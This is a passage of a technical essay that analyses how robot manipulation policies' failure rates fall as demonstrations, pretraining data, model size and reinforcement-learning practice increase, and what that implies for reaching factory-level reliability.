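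Some evidence from real hardware suggests that tolerance matters this much. In *From Teleoperation to Long-Horizon Dexterity*, Abbas, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained a five-fingered robot hand to plug in a network cable. Their best compact policy kept 80 to 100 percent of its insertions when they changed the lighting, the background or the site. With a tighter socket, it succeeded in 0 to 40 percent of trials.

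### Changing the system while keeping the data

Abbas and colleagues also show that choices unrelated to the amount of data can greatly affect a policy's success rate. They tested 281 policies in about 1,700 real trials and compared pairs of policies that differed in one respect. Cropping the 3D camera data to the area around the connector raised the share of successful pickups from 0 to 100 percent. For a policy built on π0.5, predicting absolute positions instead of relative movements raised the share of successful insertions from 30 to 100 percent in one configuration and from 89 to 100 percent in another. However, none of fifteen adjustments to the grasping policy's training settings and network size clearly beat the defaults.

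Many of these rates come from only ten trials, and ten successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate as low as 69 percent. A jump from 0 to 100 percent is far too large to be chance, but the study provides little evidence on whether the best version would succeed 95 or 99.9 percent of the time.

Lin and colleagues found similar effects in the pouring task. With the same demonstrations, a larger pretrained image network raised the score from 0.66 to 0.90, while the same large network without pretraining scored 0.03. Enlarging the part of the model that generates actions did not improve performance.

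For a developer stuck at 60 percent success, this suggests checking the cameras and the action format before hiring more operators. The effect of such changes near 99 percent is less clear. They could raise α, which would reduce the data needed for each further nine, or they could only raise the starting success rate and leave α unchanged. Xu and colleagues' results weakly suggest that α would rise, since α for the peg went from 0.19 to 0.72 as the clearance moved away from the limit, but nobody has measured this at high success rates.

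### Better demonstrations and mixed sources

In *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how operators' experience affects the number of demonstrations a policy needs. They trained policies for two simulated tasks on recordings from either experienced or inexperienced operators. For placing a nut on a rod within 25 seconds, policies trained on the inexperienced group's recordings needed 1.55 times as many demonstrations to reach the same success rate. Much of the difference was due to slowness, as the factor fell to 1.11 when the limit was 100 seconds. On a task that involved moving a can, a longer limit only reduced the factor from 1.88 to 1.61.

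Longer limits don't help a factory with a fixed cycle time, so the figures for the stricter limits are the relevant ones. The inexperienced operators also took almost twice as long per demonstration. On the nut task with the 25-second limit, hiring them would save money only if they earned less than a third of the experienced operators' hourly pay.

Combining the two groups' demonstrations worked worse than expected. If mixing did not change how useful each demonstration was, a half-and-half mixture would need 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a set from the experienced group alone, but it needed 13 percent more than that. With 100 demonstrations and the longer time limit, the mixture also did worse than the inexperienced group's data alone, at 47 percent against 52 percent.

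One likely reason is that operators perform the same movement at different speeds, so the training data pairs the same image with conflicting actions. Shi and colleagues corrected for speed in both pretraining and fine-tuning and raised their average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as they gained from 2.5 times the pretraining data. In *Quality over Quantity*, Lee, Min and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each demonstration reduced a policy's prediction error on a separate validation set. Keeping the most useful demonstrations also improved policies, both in simulation and on real robots.

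A factor of 1.5 or 2.5 is useful, but it is small next to the factor of 25 or more needed for another nine of reliability on the peg task. Better demonstrations matter much more if they also steepen the curve or lower a floor on the failure rate. Guo and colleagues found a hint that they steepen the curve. The sets with inexperienced operators had somewhat flatter curves, so their disadvantage grew with the amount of data. But none of the nut policies averaged much above 57 percent success, so the experiment can't show what happens near production reliability.

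Simulated demonstrations are an easy way to add training data, but the gains from adding more seem to level off. In *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining of Diffusion Policies for Planar Pushing*, Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had a robot push a T-shaped block to a target. With 50 real demonstrations it succeeded in 10 of 20 trials, and adding simulated ones raised this to as many as 19. To follow the trend further, the team used a second simulator as a stand-in for the real world and ran 200 trials per policy. Performance levelled off as they added data from the first simulator, and only more data from the stand-in raised that plateau. Inaccurate physics seemed to matter more than inaccurate images.

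Real and computer-generated demonstrations can complement each other. In *Real2Render2Real* (2025), a diffusion policy trained to put a mug on a coffee maker succeeded 40 percent of the time with 150 real demonstrations, 53 percent with 1,000 computer-generated ones and 87 percent with both. A larger pretrained model gained nothing from the combination and stayed at about 73 percent.

### Results above 95 percent

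In some experiments, failures do fall quickly as demonstrations are added. Wei and colleagues' robot went from 10 failures in 20 trials to none when real demonstrations increased from 50 to 150. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), a parcel-handling policy succeeded in 27 of 100 attempts with 50 demonstrations, 44 with 100, and all 100 with 297. Even if the final policy's true failure rate was 3 percent, the highest plausible rate after 100 straight successes, α was around 2.5 or more between the last two dataset sizes. At that rate, another nine of reliability takes only about two and a half times the data.

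This fits the theory that errors fall much faster than a power law once the demonstrations cover a limited set of situations. But such a policy may be reliable only within that set. When the researchers made the movements after the grasp 50% faster, a policy that had never failed at normal speed completed 91 of 100 attempts, while the script it had learned from completed 99. More demonstrations at normal speed brought no matching improvement at double speed.

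*Copper-Policy* (2026) reports an average score of 96.3 on real robots across towel folding, placing a banana and stacking bowls, with 300 demonstrations per task. The score gives half credit for imperfect folds. The policy fully succeeded in 142 of 150 trials, or 94.7 percent. It stacked the bowls in all 50 attempts, but that is too few to rule out a failure rate of almost 6 percent.

The highest figure comes from simulation, with a system that did not train a policy. In *Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026), the language model GPT-6 Astra controlled a robot through software tools and averaged 99.9 percent on LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. It averaged 92.4 percent on a version that changes the cameras, lighting, layout and other conditions.

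More data does not always raise success rates. For many combinations of policy and task in *RoboManipBaselines* (2025), success did not improve steadily with more demonstrations and sometimes fell. In *GrOMP* (2025), a policy for inserting a USB plug succeeded about 40 percent of the time with 10 demonstrations and almost never with more, which the researchers had not expected. In *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a small network given 60 times more data to learn a table game got better at predicting the expert's moves but did no better in the game, probably because its errors compounded.

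Where robots do improve steadily at a hard task, the amount of data needed for production reliability is easy to estimate and discouragingly large. *SuperSuit* (2026) reports that a mobile robot stacked crates successfully in 4, 8, 12 and 15 of 20 trials after 60, 110, 210 and 410 demonstrations. The failure rate fell roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations raised to the power of −0.6, so each tenfold reduction in failures would take about 44 times the data. If that trend continued without a floor, 99.9 percent success would take around 3.6 million demonstrations. Recording 410 demonstrations by teleoperation takes about 31 hours, so one operator would need about 135 working years to record 3.6 million.

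## Larger pretraining datasets and larger models

The experiments in the previous section mostly varied the demonstrations of a particular task. A robot foundation model trains on thousands of hours of other recordings before it trains on those demonstrations. In the failure-rate formula, more pretraining might only lower the constant c, so that a robot reaches each success rate with fewer demonstrations. It would improve production reliability more if it also raised the exponent α or lowered the error floor ε₀.

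### Prediction error and model size

Testing a robot thousands of times is slow, so developers often judge pretraining by validation error. They set some recordings aside, have the model predict the movements in them, and measure how far the predictions are from what the person did.

The company Generalist AI measured this for GEN-0, a model it pretrained on over 270,000 hours of real-world manipulation data. According to Gao and colleagues, validation error after post-training fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data. Models with about one billion parameters stopped improving as the data grew, while those with seven billion or more kept improving. A small network can therefore create a floor of its own, as it did in the simulated ball-rolling task. These are prediction errors on the company's own tasks, so the power law doesn't give a success rate. (A later section covers the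 99 percent success reported for its successor, GEN-1.)

The electronics company Xiaomi measured both error and success in *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026). It pretrained a model with 5 billion parameters on 12.5, 25, 50 and 100 percent of about 20,000 hours of recordings from hand-held grippers. More data gave lower validation error. With the two smallest datasets, the error fell at first and then rose as training went on, a sign that the model was memorizing the recordings. Xiaomi also trained models with roughly 2, 5 and 10 billion parameters on all 20,000 hours. The error varied less with model size than with the amount of data, and Xiaomi concluded that data was the main bottleneck.

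Xiaomi then gave every model the same post-training on robot data and tested each one on four household tasks, such as storing shoes and tidying a sofa. The post-training data included these tasks, but not the places or objects used in the tests.

| Pretraining on gripper recordings | Parameters | Success in new places |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 billion | 26% |
| 2,500 hours | 5 billion | 53% |
| 10,000 hours | 5 billion | 69% |
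| 20,000 hours | 5 billion | 75% |
| 20,000 hours | 2 billion | 61% |
| 20,000 hours | 10 billion | 79% |

Eight times as much data cut the failure rate from 47 to 25 percent. A model about four times as large cut it by nearly the same proportion, from 39 to 21 percent. Size therefore mattered more for success than one would expect from the validation errors. Xiaomi varied the amount of data only for the 5-billion-parameter model, so the results don't show whether its smallest model would have stopped improving with more data, as Generalist's smallest model did.

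### Success rates as pretraining grows

As Xiaomi increased its pretraining data from 2,500 to 20,000 hours, the failure rate fell as a power law with an exponent of about 0.3. If that trend continued with post-training held fixed, each further tenfold reduction in the failure rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9% success, would take about 2,000 times as much pretraining data.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model*, pretrained only on robot data, using up to 20,000 hours of teleoperation from nine types of two-armed robot. On 25 real tasks, success rose steadily as the data increased from 3,000 to 20,000 hours, with no sign of levelling off. But on the full benchmark of 100 tasks, with 130 demonstrations per task for post-training, the best version succeeded in only 16.9 percent of trials, compared with 13.0 percent for π0.5. At such low success rates, the upward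 trend gives little information about where success will level off.

The benchmark also suggests that it matters which robots the pretraining data comes from. NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6 succeeded in 14 percent of trials on a robot that was common in its pretraining data, about the same as π0.5. On the other three robots, it succeeded in only 3 to 6 percent of trials, well below π0.5 on two of them.

In *UniWAM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a world-action model, which predicts both how the camera image will change and what the robot should do. They tested it on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. The robot learned from demonstrations in tidy scenes and was then tested with random backgrounds, clutter, lighting and table heights. As pretraining grew from 250 to 5,000 hours of robot data, success rose from 35 to 67 percent, an exponent of about 0.23.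 Adding first-person video of people lowered success when there was little data and raised it at about 1,000 hours and above.

The broadest evidence is Sartor and Thompson's 2025 meta-analysis of 327 papers. Gao and colleagues summarize it as showing that robot performance generally improves as a power law in data, model size and computing power, and that it improves faster than performance on language tasks. Because the analysis averages over very different tasks and measures, it supports the general trend better than any particular exponent.

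### Fifty thousand hours of human video

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a much wider range of dataset sizes in *Open-HumanWAM*. They pretrained world-action models on 100 to 50,000 hours of first-person video, mostly from the internet, of people working with their hands. The videos were labeled with hand movements. The team then post-trained each model on RoboTwin 2.0 with 50 demonstrations per task, all recorded in tidy scenes with a single head camera.

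Each success rate comes from 2,500 simulated trials, 50 for each of the 50 tasks. In the familiar test, the scene looked as it did in the demonstrations. A second test changed only the backgrounds and table textures. The hardest test also added clutter, varied the lighting and moved the table up or down by as much as 3 cm.

The team ran the experiment with two versions of the model. The video-first version generates a short video of what should happen next and then works out the actions that would produce it. It gave these results:

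| Human video | Familiar scenes | New backgrounds | Everything varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 29.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 hours | 87.4–89.0% | 49.1% | 21.5% |
| 5,000 hours | 87.4–89.0% | 62.4% | 32.2% |
| 50,000 hours | 87.4–89.0% | 73.2% | 42.9% |

As the amount of video increased 500-fold, success in familiar scenes stayed between 87.4 and 89.0 percent, about the same as with no video. Success with new backgrounds rose by 24 points, or about 9 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, it would reach 88 percent at about 2.3 million hours of video. Success on the hardest test would reach 88 percent at about 24 billion hours. Even then, the robot would fail about one attempt in eight unless something other than more video raised its success in familiar scenes.

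The direct version computes actions from the current image without generating a video. The team tested it with only up to 10,000 hours of human video. In familiar scenes, its success rate rose from 71.2 percent with 100 hours to 80.0 percent with 10,000, compared with 69.5 percent without human video. With new backgrounds, it rose from 25.2 to 58.1 percent.

The direct version with 10,000 hours of video still did worse in familiar scenes than the video-first version with none. In a separate comparison where both versions had 1,000 hours of video, generating video first raised success in familiar scenes from 76.3 to 83.6 percent. Predicting absolute positions relative to the camera, instead of movements relative to the hand's current position, raised it to 88.5 percent. Together, these two changes cut the failure rate by half, while a hundredfold increase in video cut the direct version's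 failure rate by less than a third.

Fitting a power law through the first and last points of each experiment gives a rough price for another nine from pretraining alone:

| Experiment | Success | α | Pretraining data multiplier per nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Xiaomi-Robotics-1*, new places | 53% to 75% | 0.30 | 2,000 |
| Chen and colleagues, everything varied | 35% to 67% | 0.23 | 26,000 |
| Ma and colleagues, video-first, new backgrounds | 49% to 73% | 0.10 | 5 billion |
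| Ma and colleagues, direct, familiar scenes | 71% to 80% | 0.08 | 4 trillion |

The largest multipliers are too far beyond the data to be forecasts. But all four exponents are well below the 0.47 to 0.84 that Lin and colleagues found when they added demonstrations of a single task in new settings. A company that wants one task done reliably in known conditions would probably gain more from more data on that task than from a larger general pretraining set.

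Labels and task variety matter as well as the amount of video. In one of Ma and colleagues' comparisons, a model trained on 1,000 hours of video succeeded in 13 percent of trials with new backgrounds when none of the video had hand-movement labels, and in 35 percent when half of it did. At equal length, models also did better when the video covered 2,288 tasks than when it covered a few hundred or fewer.

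### Breadth or a higher ceiling

The lack of improvement in familiar scenes suggests that pretraining helps a robot handle more situations without making it more reliable in those it already knows. Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern in a second experiment with a different model. Increasing its pretraining data from 2,005 to 14,618 hours of robot data raised success in familiar scenes from 87.2 to 89.8 percent, and adding 45,938 hours of human video left it near 89 percent. With everything varied, success rose from 59.9 to 70.8 percent with the larger robot dataset, and to 74.4 percent when the human video was added.

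The team's explanation is that the task demonstrations already teach the robot most of what the familiar test requires. If so, pretraining should help more when demonstrations are scarce, and it did. With 10 demonstrations per task, the success rate on the familiar test rose from 34.5 percent without human video to 44.2 percent with 500 hours and 50.1 percent with 5,000 hours.

Results on a real robot also fit this explanation. Ma and colleagues post-trained a policy on 50 demonstrations for each of four tasks, including folding a towel and tidying a desk. Under familiar conditions, the policy succeeded in 23 of 40 trials without pretraining on human video and in 35 with 50,000 hours of it. When the team changed the tablecloth or the lighting, this pretraining raised the number of successes from 1 in 40 trials to 27. Pretraining can therefore make a robot more reliable in familiar conditions,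 at least when demonstrations alone leave plenty of room to improve.

The limit near 88 percent also partly reflects the test setup. Adding wrist cameras to the video-first version raised success in familiar cases from 88.5 to 90.6 percent. A final version that also had additional training on human video filmed from the head and wrists, and longer post-training, reached 92.1 percent. A wrist camera helped in the peg task too.

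The way the team chose models may also hide small differences. It saved each model at several points during pretraining, post-trained and tested every saved copy, and reported the best result separately for each kind of test, so the reported results would not reveal a model that peaked early and then got worse. With 2,500 trials, the margin of error at 88 percent is about ±1.3 points, so a change of a point or so in familiar success could also be chance. An average over 50 tasks can also stay flat if most tasks are nearly solved and a few almost always fail. A factory would want to know whether the failures are concentrated this way, because a few impossible tasks matter little to a plant that needs one of the others.

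Even under the conditions of the demonstrations, the model still failed about 12 percent of the time after pretraining on 50,000 hours of human video. The flat line doesn't prove that pretraining has a ceiling, however.

### What pretraining saves

Toyota Research Institute compared pretrained policies with policies trained on a single task in 1,800 real and 47,000 simulated trials. In the real trials, testers didn't know which policy was running, so their expectations could not affect the scores. According to Gao and colleagues' summary, a pretrained and fine-tuned policy needed 3 to 5 times less data from the task to match a single-task policy. Its advantage grew when conditions differed from those in training. Pretrained policies had mixed results without fine-tuning.

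Needing 3 to 5 times fewer demonstrations saves operators time, but it adds much less than one nine of reliability. With α = 0.5, it means 1.7 to 2.2 times fewer failures for the same number of demonstrations, which would raise a robot's success rate from 90 percent to between 94 and 96 percent. To gain a whole nine this way, pretraining would have to replace 99 of every 100 demonstrations. The saving might grow with larger pretraining sets, or pretraining might change α itself, but a single comparison between pretrained and single-task policies can't show whether either happens.

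Xiaomi's model also learned new tasks from less data than its competitors. With 36 hours of demonstrations across four new tasks, it succeeded in 75 percent of trials, compared with 40 percent for π0.5. On the easiest task, packing a box, every model reached 100 percent once it had four times as much data. These rates are rough because each model had only ten trials per task.

Pretraining cannot yet replace demonstrations of the task. Ma and colleagues gave a real robot 20 tasks without any task-specific training, showing it a picture of the desired result for each. A model pretrained only on 14,618 hours of robot data succeeded in 20 percent of 200 trials. Adding 45,938 hours of human video raised this to 30.5 percent, though performance on some tasks got worse. The robot lifted a block in 8 of ten trials before the video was added and 3 after, but in 9 when robot data made up half of every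 training batch. With ten trials per task, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

Broader pretraining data could still matter for production reliability, because a robot that handles ordinary cycles well fails mostly in rare situations. Suppose one cycle in 100 is as unusual for the robot as the new backgrounds were in Ma and colleagues' test, and the robot never fails in the other 99. Without human video, it would fail in 71 percent of the unusual cycles and succeed in 99.3 percent of all cycles. With 50,000 hours of video, it would fail in 27 percent of the unusual cycles and succeed in 99.7 percent of all cycles. The gain is less than half a nine, but it requires no extra demonstrations on the factory floor. It is unknown whether the gain would carry over from a new tablecloth to a torn bag or a bent part. The robot would also first have to become nearly perfect at ordinary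 cycles.

Even a model with a high success rate can fail much more often when conditions change. Chen and colleagues' model succeeded in 99.2 percent of trials on the simulated LIBERO tasks and in 92.6 percent on a version with altered conditions, so its failure rate rose about ninefold, from 0.8 to 7.4 percent.

### From prediction error to task success

Many of the most impressive scaling results, including GEN-0's, are for validation error. Forecasting reliability from them would require knowing how task success depends on that error. Evidence is mixed on whether success improves as validation error falls.

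In Xiaomi's experiments, more data and larger models lowered the error and raised overall success. Chen and colleagues found that success rose as validation error fell and concluded that the error can indicate how well a model controls a robot. Ma and colleagues describe earlier work in which pretraining on human video gave lower validation error than pretraining on the same amount of robot data. In their own tests, human video also gave higher success rates at 500 hours or more. They also report that Dyna Robotics extended pretraining on human video to a million hours and found a scaling law for prediction error, with matching improvements in task performance. In a driving study that Gao and colleagues cite, larger models and more data improved both prediction and simulated driving.

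However, Gao and colleagues cite robomimic, a robot-learning study that compared copies of a policy saved at different stages of training. The copy with the lowest validation error performed significantly worse than the copy that succeeded most often. Across the six versions of Google's policy mentioned in the first section, prediction error was only weakly related to success. Gao and colleagues conclude that nobody has yet established a dependable link between the two.

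Much of this conflict arises because the studies compared different things. Lower validation error tends to accompany greater success when researchers enlarge the dataset and keep the rest of the system the same, but it is a poor guide for choosing between designs or stages of training. There are exceptions even when only the dataset grows, such as the table-game player that got better at predicting an expert's moves without playing any better.

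Validation error may not predict task success well because it averages over every moment of a recording. For most of those moments the arm is moving through empty space, where a few millimetres rarely matter, but success may depend on the fraction of a second when the gripper closes. Good movements that differ from the recorded one also raise the error, and the error doesn't cover situations that result from the robot's own mistakes.

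Even a reliable link would not show how quickly success improves as the error falls. Suppose a part fits whenever the robot places it within a fixed tolerance, and the placement errors follow a bell curve. If the standard deviation of the error is half the tolerance, the robot succeeds 95.4 percent of the time. Reducing the standard deviation by 39 percent would raise success to 99.9 percent. If the standard deviation fell in proportion to the amount of data raised to the power of −0.1, this reduction would take about 145 times as much data, far less than the exponents for success suggest.

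Validation error can fall without reducing failures when the failures come from rare, large mistakes, such as grasping the wrong part once in 200 attempts. Validation error is averaged over millions of recorded moments, so these mistakes barely affect it. Developers could halve it by making ordinary movements more accurate and still have a failure rate of 0.5 percent.

The fitted laws can also break down before they reach production reliability. Chen and colleagues fitted their validation error L to the amount of pretraining data D, in hours:

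L(D) = 0.03205 − 0.00302 · ln(D).

The line matches their measurements closely (R² = 0.983, where 1 is a perfect fit). But it reaches zero error at about 41,000 hours, less than the amount of human video Ma and colleagues used, and then turns negative, which is impossible for a squared error. The actual curve must therefore flatten at some point, and measurements up to 5,000 hours of robot data can't show whether that happens before or after the robot becomes reliable enough for a factory.

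## Learning from the robots' own successes and failures

Demonstrations and videos of people mostly show tasks going well. They rarely show a gripper holding two sheets of cardboard stuck together, or a coffee filter at slightly the wrong angle. A robot gets into these situations through its own mistakes, so recordings of its attempts contain them about as often as they occur. The recordings also show what happened next, so a learning algorithm can compare the movements that led to recovery with those that led to failure.

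Training a robot to copy all of its own attempts would teach it to repeat its mistakes, as Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) points out. One solution, a practical form of DAgger, is for a person to take over when the robot goes wrong and demonstrate the recovery. Another is reinforcement learning, which scores movements by how the attempt turned out. Because this trains the robot to succeed, the operators' failure rate no longer limits the robot as it does in behavior cloning.

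Practice can only reinforce what a robot has done at least once. If it has never managed to pack a torn bag, a person has to show it how.

### How RECAP works

Physical Intelligence combined both solutions in a method called RECAP. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company used it to train a model, also called π∗0.6. The team first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, then fine-tunes it on demonstrations of one task and lets it practice. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an operator takes over to correct mistakes.

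A second, smaller network, the value function, learns to estimate how well an attempt is going. It uses the camera images and the instruction to predict V, which is minus the number of time steps left until success. Failed attempts get a large negative value. V therefore rises as the robot makes progress and drops when it fumbles.

The next step is to find out which movements helped. The robot makes 50 steps a second, and RECAP compares V now with V one second later:

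advantage = −50 + V(50 steps later) − V(now).

The −50 accounts for the 50 steps that pass in one second. If the value function predicts 1,000 more steps and then, a second later, predicts 900, the advantage is −50 − 900 + 1,000 = 50, so the robot did better than predicted. If a bad grasp instead raises the prediction to 1,300 steps, the advantage is −350. The grasp itself gets the low score, even if the attempt only fails a minute later, when the part won't go in.

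RECAP then labels each movement positive if its advantage exceeds a threshold and negative otherwise. The team usually set the threshold so that about 40 percent of the data from practice counted as positive. Human corrections always count as positive. The policy trains on all the data, with the label as an extra input. In the notation of the first section, the policy becomes π(Aₜ | oₜ, Iₜ), where Iₜ is the label. When the robot is on the job, the label is always "positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that went better than expected.

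After each round of practice, the team retrains both networks on all the data collected for the task so far. They start from the pretrained versions each time, because continuing from the last round could let errors build up.

How the policy uses the data matters a great deal. When Amin and colleagues applied two established reinforcement learning methods to the same practice data, neither improved much on the policy trained from demonstrations.

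### What practice achieved

| Task | Time limit | Attempts collected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 600 without corrections | Over 90% success, 50% more throughput |
| Folding varied laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 without corrections, 287 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 without corrections, 429 with | Throughput more than doubled, failures about halved |
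| Assembling and labeling boxes | 600 seconds | 1,200 without corrections, 720 with | About 90% success at folding and at labeling, throughput doubled |

Throughput means successful attempts per hour, so it rises when the robot works faster or fails less often. The baseline is the same model after fine-tuning on demonstrations. The final success rate was above 90 percent on every task except the varied laundry. In a stricter test, where a T-shirt counted only if the collar faced up, two rounds of about 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97 percent.

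Physical Intelligence also ran the robots for long periods. One made espresso from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m., and another assembled 59 chocolate boxes in a factory without interruption. By the rule of three, the true interruption rate could still be as high as about one in 20 boxes.

According to Kadam and Parsa, RECAP more than doubles throughput on the hardest tasks and roughly halves failures. That is a large gain for a few hundred attempts, but halving the failure rate adds only 0.3 nines of reliability (log₁₀ 2). Adding a full nine means cutting failures tenfold, which takes 3.3 halvings. Going from 90 to 99.9 percent reliability takes 6.6 halvings, or seven rounds of practice if every round works as well as the first.

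The number of attempts in seven rounds depends on whether each round needs a fixed number of attempts or a fixed number of failures. The espresso round used 843 attempts, so seven rounds of that size would take about 5,900. But a robot that succeeds 99.8 percent of the time fails fewer than twice in 843 attempts, which gives it little to learn from. If each round has to contain about 84 failures, as the first would at 90 percent success, the number of attempts doubles every round and the total is about 107,000. At 200 seconds each, that is about 6,000 robot-hours, or a month for ten robots working 20 hours a day.

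This would take far less data than most of the earlier estimates for demonstrations, since it corresponds to a scaling exponent of 1. But it assumes the failure rate keeps halving, and Amin and colleagues report at most two rounds per task. On T-shirts and shorts, the second round mostly made the robot faster.

### Perfect scores

Some studies report no failures after a robot has practiced. An early example is HIL-SERL, a method from *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in which a person corrects the robot during training while a small network learns from the robot's attempts. In *RL-100*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) report that HIL-SERL succeeded every time on varied tasks, including some that need two arms. They add that such experiments typically used short tasks and restricted how far the robot could turn its wrist.

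Lei and colleagues' method, RL-100, has three stages. A small policy first imitates demonstrations. It then improves over several rounds, each using stored recordings of its own attempts. Finally, it practices with frequent updates to remove the remaining failures. This last stage takes the most resources on real robots. The average success rate across eight tasks rose from 68 percent after the first stage to 92 percent after the second. After the third, the robots succeeded in all 1,000 test trials.

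Training used about 14 hours of robot data per task on average, made up of 1.8 hours of demonstrations, 6.5 hours of attempts in the second stage and 5.6 hours in the third. The tasks included pouring, folding towels and boxes, unscrewing a nut and loading an orange juicer.

The 1,000 trials cover eight tasks and two versions of each policy, one that refines every action in ten steps and a faster one that needs a single step. For safety reasons, the team did not test the faster version on removing the squeezed orange. Most combinations had only 50 trials.

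| Result | Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks, per version | 50 | 5.8% |
| Placing oranges, ten-step version | 100 | 3.0% |
| Folding towels, one-step version | 250 | 1.2% |
| All tasks and versions together | 1,000 | 0.3% |

Even the pooled figure allows three times as many failures as 99.9 percent reliability does, and because it is an average over tasks, one task could be worse. Collecting the missing evidence would be fairly quick. The robot folds a box in about 41 seconds, so 3,000 trials would take about 35 hours, plus resets.

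RL-100 is still some of the best evidence that failure rates can fall quickly when success rates are already high. Between the second and third stages, the average failure rate fell from 8.2 percent to probably no more than 0.3 percent, a gain of about 1.4 nines, after an average of 434 more attempts per task. The parcel-handling policy in an earlier section also improved steeply on a narrow task.

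The robots' reliability did not fully carry over to new conditions. Success averaged 90 percent across changes such as pouring water instead of nuts, handling towels of a new shape and working with extra objects in the way. A pouring policy succeeded only 60 percent of the time with a new container, even after one to three hours of further training. The juicing robot, however, served customers for about seven hours without a failure in a shopping mall where it had not trained.

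### Practice with large models

The policies in RL-100 are small and each does one task. Retraining a model with billions of parameters from a few hours of practice is harder. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) therefore left the large model unchanged and trained an extra network to compress the model's internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the "RL token". A small network uses this token to adjust the movement the large model proposes, and another small network estimates how likely the adjusted movement is to succeed. A penalty keeps the adjustments small, so the robot tries variations on a movement that already makes sense.

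The team tested this on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a network cable and a charger. It concentrated practice on the few seconds of each task that need the most precision. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts, or 15 minutes to 5 hours of robot data. Success on the screw task rose from 20 to 65 percent. The cable and charger policies were already fairly reliable and mainly gained speed, becoming about three times as fast in the difficult part. Half of the robot's cable insertions were faster than every human demonstration. The robot had learned to press and wiggle the connector, which none of the demonstrators did.

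Each of these tests had 50 trials, so even a method with a perfect score could plausibly have a failure rate of nearly 6 percent. The team also ran HIL-SERL on the cable task with the same amount of data, and it failed to learn. They attribute this to a control rate of 50 commands a second instead of 10, and to the lack of a limit on where the robot could move. A method's perfect score on one setup is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform on another.

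Other results are weaker. In *Scaling by Diversified Experience for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), reinforcement learning added at most 15 percentage points on long tasks such as folding a shirt. Training also diverged within 1,000 updates when the team applied a standard update rule to expert demonstrations. They stabilised it by mixing in similar moments from the demonstrations and training the model simply to imitate those.

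Average success can also rise without every task improving. In simulations reported in *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a common reinforcement learning algorithm raised π0.5's average success on 12 tasks from 51 to 60 percent. Success at stamping a seal stayed at 28 percent, and at handing over a microphone it fell from 38 to 33 percent, although a drop that size could be chance with 128 trials.

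### Sharing experience across a fleet

A fleet of robots can collect failures faster than a single robot by pooling them. *SOP* (2026) connects robots from the Chinese maker AgiBot to a central computer. The robots upload their attempts and any human corrections, the computer keeps training one shared policy, and the robots receive new versions within seconds to tens of seconds. The system works with RECAP or with HG-DAgger, a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail.

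Ten robots practiced for three hours on restocking groceries, folding laundry and assembling boxes. With HG-DAgger, the shared policy reached 94, 96 and 98 percent success. The 98 percent is 49 successes in 50 trials, so the true failure rate could be as high as 9 percent. HG-DAgger did better than RECAP, especially on groceries, where RECAP's value function had to estimate progress with hundreds of different products.

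The team also compared practice with more demonstrations. Another 80 hours of demonstrations raised a policy's success rate from about 57 percent to 61 percent, while three hours of practice raised the same starting policy to 80 percent. Practice still did not replace pretraining, since policies that started from more pretraining data also finished with higher success rates. The three hours are clock time, during which up to four robots practiced at once while people corrected them.

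A further experiment varied the number of robots on the grocery task, again with three hours of practice.

| Robots | Success after three hours | Time to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 174 minutes |
| 2 | 88.7% | 127 minutes |
| 4 | 92.5% | 72 minutes |

The failure rate fell as a power law in the number of robots, with an exponent of about 0.69. If that trend held, each tenfold cut in the failure rate would take 28 times as many robots, or 28 times as much practice per robot. Reaching 99.9 percent reliability would take about 2,100 robots practicing for three hours each, or 100 robots practicing for 63 hours each if only total practice time matters. This forecast is weak because it rests on only three data points. The failure rate fell less steeply from two robots to four than in the previous step, and extrapolating from the later step alone would raise the estimate from 2,100 robots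 to nearly 6,000. The grocery test has only 200 trials, so the difference between two and four robots could also be due to chance.

Researchers have since tried the same approach on larger fleets. *Learning while Deploying* (2026) describes 16 two-armed robots that shared one policy across eight tasks, some of which take three to five minutes. Success reached 95 percent on average, with the largest gains on the longest tasks. That still leaves a failure rate about 50 times higher than 99.9 percent success would allow.

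### Two thousand failures a day

Fleets are most useful when failures are rare. Suppose a robot runs 100 cycles an hour for 20 hours a day and fails on 0.1 percent of those cycles. It runs 2,000 cycles a day and fails on 2 of them. A thousand such robots run two million cycles a day and fail on 2,000.

The espresso calculation assumed 84 failures per round of practice. At 99.9 percent success, one robot would take six weeks to produce that many, and the fleet would take 50 minutes. Even at 99.999 percent, the fleet would produce 84 failures in about four days. A problem that affects one cycle in a million would occur twice a day across the fleet, but only about once every 500 days on a single robot.

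How much this helps depends on the exponent, α. A thousand times as much experience adds 3α nines of reliability, which is about two for the exponent in the SOP experiment. It would add less than one if the exponent were 0.3, as in Xiaomi's pretraining results.

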